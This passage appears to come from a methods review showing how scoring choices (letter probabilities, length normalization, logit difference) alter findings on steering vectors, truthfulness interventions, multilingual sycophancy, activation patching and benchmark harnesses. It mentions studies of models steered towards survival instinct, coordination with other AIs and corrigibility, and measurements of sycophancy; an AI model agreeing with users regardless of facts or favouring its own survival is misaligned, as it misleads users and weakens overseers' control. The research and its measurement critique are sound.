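*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same metric on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering vectors were made from seven kinds of prompt, and about a third of all test samples moved the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends this work and reports shares of 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt type. For single datasets, the share ranged from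 3% to 50%.

These percentages count every fall in the logit difference, however small. A drop from 5.0 to 4.9 counts, even though the model would still give the same answer with almost the same confidence. The percentages therefore don't measure how often steering changed an answer for the worse.

Some of the falls may be large, though. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) looked separately at questions where the model already preferred the target letter. On these questions, CAA lowered the letter's average probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. They suggest this happens because the vector is meant to turn undesired answers into desired ones, and nothing in how it is built protects answers that are already right.

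Braun's more general explanation is that no single vector suits all the questions in a dataset when their activation differences point in different directions. The effect of the answer labels is one example of this. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences pointed in similar directions. This explanation is plausible, but activations for the standard prompts are recorded at the answer token and the test also reads answer tokens, so part of the correlation could come from how the model represents letters rather than the behaviour.

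None of these wrong-way percentages comes from written replies, so it is unknown whether a third of those would also move the wrong way. Braun and colleagues list using one model and only multiple-choice data as a limitation, and Tan and colleagues also recommend going beyond multiple choice.

### Steering vectors and written replies

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test steering in open-ended contexts like those in which people will use it. In one example, they steered a model towards corrigibility, the willingness to let people change it. When they asked it to authorize a more formal tone and listed two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change." When they left out the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

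Because a single prompt is weak evidence, Pres and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 wrote some continuations that showed the target behaviour and others that showed the opposite, and they measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. An effective vector should make the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. The corrigibility vector had erratic effects, and a vector for myopia, the preference for immediate rewards, made both kinds less likely. They conclude that some interventions are less effective than earlier work had reported.

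This test uses open-ended prompts and scores answer texts instead of option letters. But it still scores fixed texts by log-probability, so it can't show what a steered model would write. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's continuations may differ from what Llama 2 would write.

They also give a good reason not to discard probabilities. In one example, they steered a model towards myopia and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model replied that it would wait. But at the decisive word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have given the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely tokens, so steering had a large effect that they would have missed by reading only the one reply.

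Im and Li compared four ways to compute a steering vector on seven behaviours, scoring them first by option letters and then by having GPT-4 rate free-text replies from 1 to 10. CAA was the best method for all seven behaviours when scored by option letters. When scored on free-text replies, it was best for four, and a vector taken from a trained classifier was best for the other three. Im and Li conclude that their findings generalize to open-ended text.

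The table compares these two methods. The letter columns show the target letter's average probability when steering towards the behaviour minus its average probability when steering away from it, in percentage points. The written columns show the corresponding difference in GPT-4's ratings.

| Behaviour | Letters, CAA | Letters, classifier | Written, CAA | Written, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
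| Refusal | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 | 42.3 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 | 20.4 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 22.7 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 8.6 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 20.0 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33.2 | 17.2 | 2.66 | 0.09 |

CAA moved every behaviour in the intended direction on both tests, and the results partly agree on which method is best. They differ on which behaviours are easy to steer. CAA moved refusal the most when scored by answer letters but hardly at all in written answers, while one-boxing moved the least by letters and the most in writing. Across the seven behaviours, the rank correlation between CAA's shifts on the two tests is −0.46. Seven behaviours are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign that a large shift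 in letters predicts a large shift in writing. Tan and colleagues' claim that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rests on letters and "Yes" or "No" alone, so it may not hold for written answers.

The two tests differ in more than the scoring rule. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for the letter test, up to 3, but used a strength of 1 in each direction for the written test. They also computed new vectors for the written test, from full answers instead of letters. The new vectors could explain why corrigibility steering worked in their written test and failed in the example from Pres and colleagues, who used vectors made from multiple-choice questions. To isolate the scoring rule, researchers would have to apply the same vector at the same strength and score the same questions both ways.

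### Truthfulness by ranking and in writing

Each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions comes with several true and false answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false. Researchers can let a model write an answer and have a judge decide whether it is true, or they can score the listed answers by log-probability. The log-probability version has two main scores:

- **MC1** is the percentage of questions on which the best true answer has a higher log-probability than every false answer.
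- **MC2** is the share of probability on the true answers. It adds up the probabilities of all the listed true answers and divides by the total for all the listed answers, then averages this over the questions.

Suppose two true answers have log-probabilities of −12 and −15, and a false one has −10. The question counts as wrong for MC1. For MC2 it scores

(e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁵) / (e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁵ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.12

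The second true answer adds only about half a percentage point, because a few nats make a large difference in probability. MC2 therefore depends mostly on the most likely answers in the list, which are often the shortest. If the best true answer has 8 tokens and the false one has 5, their per-token scores are −1.5 and −2.0, so the question would count as correct under length normalization.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of test in *Inference-Time Intervention* to evaluate a method that steers models towards true answers. They trained a simple classifier on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted the outputs of the 48 most informative heads in the direction associated with truth. The multiple-choice score in the table counts a question as right if the true answer ranks first, as MC1 does. The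 written score combines truth and informativeness, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Model and method | Written answers, before | Written answers, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, intervention | 30.5% | 43.5% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuning on true answers | 30.5% | 36.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Alpaca, intervention | 32.5% | 65.1% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
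| Vicuna, intervention | 51.5% | 74.0% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

The main finding, that the intervention makes models more truthful, holds on both tests for Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. But the gains are four to eight times as large on written answers as on multiple choice. For LLaMA 7B itself, someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would conclude that the intervention hardly works and that fine-tuning does harm. LLaMA's multiple-choice gain of 0.2 points also depends on the set-up. With more questions for finding the directions and a stronger shift, its multiple-choice score rose to 28.8%, while its written score was about the same, at 42.3%.

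The two tests can give different results because the written test accepts any true and informative answer, in any wording. On multiple choice, a model gains a point only if the probability of one particular true text overtakes that of every listed false text.

A fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged the written answers. In a blind check, people found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. Some of the gain in truthfulness came from the models saying less. Informativeness, calculated by dividing the combined score by the score for truth alone, fell from about 97% to 89% for LLaMA and from 93% to 84% for Vicuna. The combined score already accounts for this loss, so the improvement in the table isn't simply an increase in empty answers.

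From log-probabilities alone, Li and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over at least partly to other datasets. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they asked GPT-4 for a plausible false answer to each question and checked whether LLaMA gave the true answer a higher probability. With steering, its score rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. If each question had only two candidate answers, guessing would score 50%, so the unsteered model did worse than chance, which suggests that the wording or length of the answers influenced the ranking. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the score rose from 89.6% to 91.1%, and on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%. Written answers could confirm these gains, but Li and colleagues didn't report any for these datasets.

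Other work measures truthfulness only by ranking. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) train a model to recall relevant facts before it answers. They test it on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores and on FACTOR, which checks whether the true continuation of a text has the highest likelihood.

Some of the reported differences are small. Fine-tuning only the ten parts of the network most associated with false answers gave an MC1 score of 51.3%, against 50.3% for fine-tuning all layers, a difference of eight questions. Both scores are the highest reached at any point during training. The results for LLaMA 7B show that a method's effect on written answers can be far larger than its effect on the ranking, or in the opposite direction. We therefore can't tell from the multiple-choice scores how much more truthful the fine-tuned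 model's written answers became.

### Sycophancy across languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. In June 2026, Shah, Singh and colleagues measured it in six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*). They wrote prompts in which a user states an opinion, paired each prompt with one fixed reply that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and translated the prompts and replies from English into 37 other languages. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher average log-probability per token.

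They grouped the 38 languages by how much training data exists for them. The last group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

| Model | Sycophancy, 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages with almost no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
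| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues link the increase to tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In Mistral and Qwen, languages that the tokenizer cuts into more pieces had higher sycophancy rates. They argue that refusals learned in English don't transfer when the tokenizer breaks words into fragments.

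The scoring rule could produce a similar pattern. Write Lₐ and L_d for the summed log-probabilities of the agreeing and disagreeing replies, and Nₐ and N_d for their token counts. Both sums are negative, so the agreeing reply wins whenever

|Lₐ| / |L_d| < Nₐ / N_d

If both token counts double in a language, the right side stays the same. High fertility alone therefore doesn't favour either reply. The result changes if the tokenizer lengthens one reply by a larger factor than the other.

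Suppose that in English the agreeing reply has a total log-probability of −40 and the disagreeing reply −36, and both have 20 tokens. The averages per token are −2.0 and −1.8, so the model counts as not sycophantic. In another language the totals are the same, but the agreeing reply has 60 tokens and the disagreeing reply has 50. The averages are now −0.67 and −0.72, so the model counts as sycophantic, although it still gives the disagreeing reply about 55 (e⁴) times the probability of the agreeing one.

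Such an imbalance is plausible because agreeing replies tend to repeat the user's words. In one published example, the user says that taxation is "basically theft" and that "smart people" find ways around it, and the agreeing reply repeats "taxation", "theft" and "smart people". Repeated words are easy to predict, so splitting them into more tokens raises the average log-probability per token. The disagreeing replies also repeat some words, so only the token counts can show which reply benefits.

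A loss of understanding could also explain much of the increase. A model that can't read a language has no basis for choosing between the replies, so it would pick the agreeing one half the time if the scoring favoured neither. Most of the rates in the table move from about 25% towards 50%. But on safety-critical topics, several models agreed more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, well above the 50% expected by chance. These higher rates could reflect real sycophancy or a scoring rule that favours the agreeing reply.

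Two other results don't distinguish between these explanations. The increase was about the same for harmless and dangerous topics, for example 18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety training, but a language-dependent scoring effect would also be the same for all topics. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M showed almost no increase in the low-resource group, which includes many Indian languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence for the role of the tokenizer, but these two models differ from the others in both tokenizer and training data, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

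Four tests would show how far token counts drive the differences between languages:

1. **Count the tokens.** For each model and language, publish the token counts of both replies and check whether their ratio predicts the sycophancy rate better than fertility does.
2. **Rescore the replies.** Compare the same log-probabilities as raw sums and per byte. If the gap between languages shrinks sharply under both rules, token counts caused much of it. If it stays, they probably didn't.
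3. **Reverse the user's opinion.** Score the same two replies after a prompt in which the user takes the opposite view, and subtract. The replies and their token counts stay the same, so any fixed advantage of one reply cancels. A sycophantic model will still favour a reply more when the user shares its view.
4. **Read written replies.** Have fluent speakers grade what the models write in languages they write well.

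The third test matters most because it also checks whether the models respond to the user at all. Without it, a model that always prefers replies beginning with "Yes" looks sycophantic. Shah and colleagues avoided written replies because weak grammar makes them hard to grade. That is a good reason to avoid them in Khmer, but a weaker one in Hindi or Spanish.

### Eight findings compared

The table sorts the findings by what happened when researchers changed the scoring rule.

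| Finding | First scored by | Second scoring | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models share the views of particular social groups | Option letters | Letters averaged over option orders (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | Changed: similarity mostly depends on how evenly a group answers |
| A CAA vector makes a model corrigible | Option letters | Written reply to one prompt (Pres and colleagues) | Changed, in a single example |
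| CAA is the best of four steering methods | Option letters | Written replies (Im and Li) | Held for four behaviours, changed for three |
| Inference-time intervention makes models more truthful | Answer texts | Written answers (Li and colleagues) | Held, with much larger gains in writing |
| The intervention also helps on other datasets | Log-probabilities of answers | None | Exposed but untested |
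| Steering moves about a third of samples the wrong way | Logit difference | None | Exposed but untested |
| Faithful finetuning makes a model more truthful | Answer texts | None | Exposed but untested |
| Sycophancy is higher in languages with little training data | Answer texts, per token | None | Exposed but untested |

Two findings changed, one stayed the same, one gave a mixed result and four remain untested. These are selected cases, so the proportions don't show how common the problem is in alignment papers. If the researchers kept the log-probabilities and token counts of each answer, they could rescore some of the untested findings under another length rule without running a model again. These include the sycophancy rates and the results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

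## Interpretability findings that depend on the scored token

When interpretability researchers modify an internal part of a model and measure how its output changes, their conclusion about that part can depend on which token they score and how they measure the change.

### How a patching experiment works

The standard method is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

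1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.

If the third run shifts the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on. Researchers can repeat this for every component to map a circuit, which is a group of components that together perform a task.

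A classic example is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The usual measure is the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John". It averages about 3.5 on this task according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which makes the right name about 33 (e³·⁵) times as probable as the wrong one. To corrupt the prompt, researchers can change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. With LD for the logit difference, the effect of a patch is

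effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the effect is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3, so the component restores 30% of the difference. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how models solve small logic problems, also rescales the logit difference to keep the score roughly between 0 and 1.

### Why the answers are single tokens

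The names in this task are all single tokens, so that a researcher can read a name's logit directly after the prompt. Single-token names also keep positions aligned for patching, which copies activations from one position to the same position in another prompt. Replacing a one-token name with a two-token name would shift every token after it.

Longer names also break the logit difference. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Marisol" into " Mar" and "isol", and "Marlene" into " Mar" and "lene". Both names start with the same token, so the logit difference after the prompt is zero whatever the model knows. If the first tokens differ, the full comparison between two-token answers y and z is

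log P(y) − log P(z) = [logit(y₁) − logit(z₁)] + [log p(y₂ | y₁) − log p(z₂ | z₁)]

The first bracket is the ordinary logit difference. The second compares predictions that follow different tokens, so the softmax totals no longer cancel and the raw logits aren't enough to calculate it. The researcher needs an extra run for each name, and the patch may affect the first token, the second or both. These complications are routine in answer-text scoring, but they make it harder to say how much each component contributed.

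Single-token tasks favour common names, short numbers and frequent words. Results on these tasks do not show whether the same circuit handles a rare surname, a long number or a language that the tokenizer splits poorly. There seems to be no published count of how many circuit or model-editing studies score only the first token of an answer, so it is hard to say how much of the literature has this limitation.

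In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how a model puts a word back together from its pieces. They took words that have their own token, such as " table", split them artificially (" ta" and "ble"), and compared the model's internal state after the last piece with its state after the whole-word token. In Llama 2 7B, they found two stages, both concentrated in the second layer. Attention first carries information from the first piece to the last. The MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, then combines the information from both pieces. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested.

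The design needs a whole-word token for comparison. Busigin and Pinter point out that rare words, technical terms and proper names have none, although reassembly arguably matters most for these words. An artificial split is also a non-canonical tokenization, which rarely appears in training. For example, Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet" after " advance" and "d", as if the "d" began a new word. Naturally split words may cause fewer such failures, since they appear only in split form in training.

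The study also suggests that a circuit for single-token names may be missing the step that reconstructs a word from its pieces. The model needed about three layers to mostly reconstruct words split into two pieces, and about seven for words split into six. It probably has to reconstruct a long surname in the same way before it can identify who received the book.

### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

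Even with a single target token, the choice of measure affects the result. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the answer and proposed that models recall a fact about a subject mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at every token and compared two measures. The table shows the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

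| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token had the larger effect in three of the four cases, but the difference was small or absent when measured with logit differences. This shows that part of the sharp concentration came from using probability as the metric, though it doesn't refute the original hypothesis.

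Probability exaggerates some effects because it grows exponentially with the logit. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 20% to 65%, depending on the initial probability. The same contribution from a component can therefore look negligible or large. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logits are the more natural unit because each component adds its output to a running total from which the model computes the logits.

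Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. The indirect-object circuit contains two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which for probability meant a drop of at least 0.027. In the corrupted run, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head could reach the threshold only by removing nearly all of it. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and did not meet the threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head met the threshold. With the logit difference, they detected both heads in both tests.

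The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. A head that does this makes "Mary" more probable without favoring it over "John". The log-probability of "Mary" alone can't distinguish a general boost to names from a preference for "Mary" over "John". It also levels off as the probability of "Mary" approaches 1, even if the logit keeps rising.

Accuracy has a different weakness in that it changes only when the top answer does. If ten components contribute equally to the answer "Mary", accuracy may reflect only the one that happens to change the top answer. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also prefers the logit difference to the share of predictions that a patch flips.

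The logit difference can still be misleading. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model pushes all its predictions closer together, which makes the wrong answer less likely and raises the logit difference, just as restoring the right answer would. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to catch this. They also recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

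Agreement between these measures is evidence only about the token position they share. Even the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a change, is usually computed only for the next token, so it can't show whether a patch would change the second half of a name.

### A depth effect that came from spaces

Studies that average over a whole corpus score many different target tokens, and corpora differ in which tokens they contain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, show how this difference can easily lead researchers to the false conclusion that a model's early layers specialize in mathematics. They compared GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Relative to the same damage to the late layers, damage to the early layers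 seemed to hurt predictions on GSM8K more than on Wikitext.

They divided each model's layers into thirds and damaged either the first or the last third by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average over the corpus. The damage D is the accuracy before the change minus the accuracy after it. Their measure, the contextual ablation interaction, is

interaction = [D early, math − D early, encyclopedia] − [D late, math − D late, encyclopedia]

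Suppose damage to the early layers lowers accuracy by 6 points on mathematics and 2 on the encyclopedia, while damage to the late layers lowers it by 5 and 4. The interaction is (6 − 2) − (5 − 4) = 3 points, or +0.03. A positive value would suggest that the early layers are specialized for mathematics.

In their main test, they compared the model's top prediction with the third token after the visible text instead of the next token, which the model learned to predict. The table breaks down the result by the type of token the model had to predict.

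| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.821 | +0.715 |
| Content words only | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, weighted in Wikitext's proportions | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Numbers, punctuation and function words such as "the" also had negative values in all three models. Whitespace alone makes the overall result positive.

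These models' tokenizers encode the space before a number as a separate token, so in "The answer is 9" the model has to predict the space after "is" before it predicts "9". With Qwen's tokenizer, whitespace makes up 8.1% of the target tokens in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext.

When Li and colleagues damaged the late layers, the models defaulted to a common token. On GSM8K this was a lone space, which became Qwen's top prediction at 70% of positions, whether or not a space belonged there. Accuracy on whitespace targets rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95% in the three models. On Wikitext, the models defaulted to a comma or " and", so accuracy on whitespace changed far less. The measured damage to the late layers was therefore a large negative number for spaces in mathematics, and subtracting it made the interaction positive. In Qwen, the late layers contributed +0.619 to the whitespace result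 and the early layers −0.101. Even for spaces, the result is not evidence that mathematics relies more on the early layers.

The overall figure for Qwen follows from these numbers. Whitespace contributes 0.081 × 0.518 = +0.042, and the other types, weighted in GSM8K's proportions, together contribute −0.021, for a total of +0.021. The remaining +0.004 or so comes from the different token mixtures of the two corpora and from averaging within each text first.

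This calculation also qualifies the paper's title. The unequal share of whitespace in the two corpora explains little of the effect by itself. If both corpora had GSM8K's proportions, the interaction would still be positive in all three models. The larger cause is how differently the damage affects spaces in GSM8K and Wikitext. Spaces are common enough in GSM8K for this difference to outweigh everything else. Removing whitespace reverses the result in every model, but giving both corpora Wikitext's proportions doesn't reverse Gemma's.

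The choice between accuracy and log-probability also affects this result. When Li and colleagues scored the target's log-probability instead of accuracy, Qwen's overall interaction was −1.03, so the apparent specialization was absent even before whitespace was excluded. Llama and Gemma still had positive values, +0.14 and +0.25. With whitespace excluded, the values for these two models were small, and their sign depended on how the remaining tokens were averaged.

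### Predicting the problem from the tokenizer

Li and colleagues also built a screen that rates a pair of corpora before anyone runs a model. It needs only the tokenized texts and uses three numbers, averaged over the three models' tokenizers:

- **Whitespace gap:** the share of whitespace targets in the first corpus minus the share in the second.
- **Token-length gap:** the average number of characters per token in the second corpus minus the average in the first.
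- **Mixture difference:** the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two corpora's proportions of token types.

A pair is high-risk if the whitespace gap is at least 0.045, the token-length gap at least 0.50 and the mixture difference at least 0.01. It is low-risk if the whitespace gap is at most 0.020 and the token-length gap at most 0.35, both in either direction. Most pairs in between are medium-risk or ambiguous. Source code gets a separate label if line breaks and indentation make up much of its whitespace, because that whitespace is part of the content.

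The screen predicted results well on new pairs. Li and colleagues fixed its labels before damaging any layers, then tested three pairs rated high or low risk on three models each. All nine results fell in the predicted range, as did six more from two pairs of benchmarks. Across all the high- and medium-risk pairs, the overall interaction was positive in 14 model results, and it became negative in all 14 without whitespace.

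The counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because each pair appears once per model and all three high-risk pairs have GSM8K as the first corpus. The screen may therefore be detecting GSM8K's format, in which solutions are full of numbers and end with "The answer is". The medium-risk pairs, based on the MATH and DROP benchmarks, are some evidence that the problem extends beyond GSM8K. Li and colleagues chose the ranges that count as a successful prediction after seeing the calibration results, and they call the evaluation exploratory.

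### How far the whitespace result reaches

The whitespace effect was strongest with one kind of damage and at one prediction distance. The effect three tokens ahead nearly vanished when Li and colleagues blended each layer's output with that of another text from the same corpus instead of with the average. It was absent when they read predictions from the late layers of the undamaged model.

With this second kind of damage, Li and colleagues found a different problem in ordinary next-token prediction. The interaction for content words was positive in five models, between +0.009 and +0.015. But the undamaged models correctly predicted more of the content words in GSM8K than in Wikitext, and damage mostly turns correct predictions into wrong ones, so GSM8K had more correct predictions to lose. After Li and colleagues gave both corpora the same proportion of words that each undamaged model had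 predicted correctly, the values ranged from −0.003 to +0.003, and none differed clearly from zero.

Li and colleagues constructed the mathematics comparison themselves, so the study doesn't overturn a particular published finding. Two of their corpus pairs come from benchmarks used to evaluate DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of early and late layers to make models more factual. They damaged these texts in their own way and did not rerun DoLa, so the study doesn't change DoLa's results.

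Studies that average next-token scores over whole corpora and then compare layers are the most exposed to this problem. A study of the indirect-object circuit is less exposed because the researcher chooses the target in every prompt. This avoids mixing tokens, but it tests only the kinds of answers the researcher selected.

### An influence-function result that mostly held

Influence functions estimate which training examples shaped a model's output. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested them by training small GPT-2-type models with and without certain kinds of sentences. For example, they removed sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", then checked whether the model still preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full data preferred the correct sentence, they used the pair to test whether influence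 functions could find the removed kind of sentence.

The study scored sentences by summed log-probability, which favours sentences with fewer tokens. Its tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole, so a correct sentence with "himself" starts at a disadvantage. A model trained without reflexives may fail the pair partly for that reason. With summed scores, the test includes too many of these pairs.

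Dividing by length causes the opposite problem with negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. The correct sentence "I'm not playing anymore" is longer than the incorrect "I'm playing anymore" because it contains "not". The model trained without such sentences got 91% of the pairs right with normalized scores, compared with 54% with summed scores. It therefore appears to have learned a rule that the researchers tried to remove from its training data, which leaves few pairs for the test.

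The table shows the share of the ten most influential sentences that had the right grammatical feature. K-FAC and TrackStar are influence methods that correct for the shape of the model's loss in different ways. GradSim, the simplest method tested, doesn't correct for it.

| Grammatical feature | Score | Pairs used | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | Summed | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
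| | Normalized | 222 | 15.9% | 23.9% | 46.2% |
| Negative polarity items | Summed | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| | Normalized | 8 | 16.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | Either | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-questions | Either | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best every time, and the order of the three methods within each feature stayed the same. The choice of score therefore doesn't change the main conclusions that influence functions generally find relevant sentences and that K-FAC is the best of the three for grammar.

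The comparison between features depends on whether scores are summed or normalized. With summed scores, the methods traced negative polarity items much better than reflexives. With normalized scores, the order reversed for K-FAC and TrackStar, and the two features were nearly tied for GradSim. The normalized figures for negative polarity items are based on only eight pairs, so the reversal is weak evidence that reflexives are easier to trace, though it is a good reason not to conclude that they are harder.

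The ranking of methods probably held because the sentence score only determines which pairs enter the test. The influence methods then take each sentence's gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's weights, and scale all the gradients to the same length before comparing them. Dividing a test sentence's loss by its token count would only shrink its gradient, and the scaling would undo that.

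However, scaling also gives very short training texts more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest this is why 22% of the top results for factual questions were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The factual tests are also more sensitive to how sentences are scored. For the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts that the training data supported fell from 20.5% with summed scores to 7.9% with normalized ones. The comparison of influence methods under both scores covers only grammar, so K-FAC's and TrackStar's similar results on facts still need to be checked under both.

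### Which findings changed

The table includes changes in the measure and changes in which tokens count, since either can alter a conclusion about the model.

| Finding | First test | Second test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models recall facts mainly at the subject's last token | Probability | Logit difference | Mixed: weaker in one set-up, reversed in the other |
| Two attention heads work against the right name | Logit difference | Probability | Mixed: probability misses one or both, for a known reason |
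| Early layers matter more for mathematics | Accuracy on all tokens | Accuracy without whitespace | Changed: reversed in three models |
| Early layers matter more for content words in mathematics | Accuracy on all content words | Same, adjusted for what the undamaged model predicts | Changed: close to zero |
| K-FAC is the best of three influence methods for grammar | Summed log-probability | Normalized log-probability | Held |
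| Reflexives are harder to trace than negative polarity items | Summed log-probability | Normalized log-probability | Changed, with few test pairs |
| A circuit in GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects | Single-token names | None in these studies | Untested for longer names |
| Models assemble words from their pieces in two stages | Artificially split words | None in these studies | Untested for naturally split words |

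Three findings changed, two gave mixed results, one held and two remain untested. These proportions are weak evidence about interpretability research in general, because four of the six tested findings come from two papers whose purpose was to look for such problems. A different result under another measure also doesn't always undermine the original finding. For example, the two heads that work against the right name are still part of the circuit, and probability misses them only because it can't fall below zero.

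## Evaluation software, standards and reporting

Most researchers use a shared evaluation program rather than write their own scoring code. Each program's developers have already chosen which tokens to score and how to adjust for length, and different programs can give the same model very different scores on the same benchmark.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, noticed that the top-ranked model, Meta's LLaMA, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the gap to differences in evaluation code. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Harness, while Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) had a third implementation of the test.

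All three programs showed the model five worked examples and listed the options under letters, but they scored different things:

- **The original code** compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- **HELM** let the model write its most likely answer and marked it wrong if it wasn't the right letter, even if it was an unrelated word.
- **The Harness**, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each with its letter and text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

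Hugging Face ran eight models through each program. The scores are percentages.

| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.1 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama 7B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

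LLaMA 65B lost 15 points under the Harness, and Falcon 40B ranked first. The weakest models gained, because they could assign high probability to plausible answer text even though they could not answer by letter.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For these eight models, it is 0.86 between HELM and the original code and 0.64 between the Harness and the original code.

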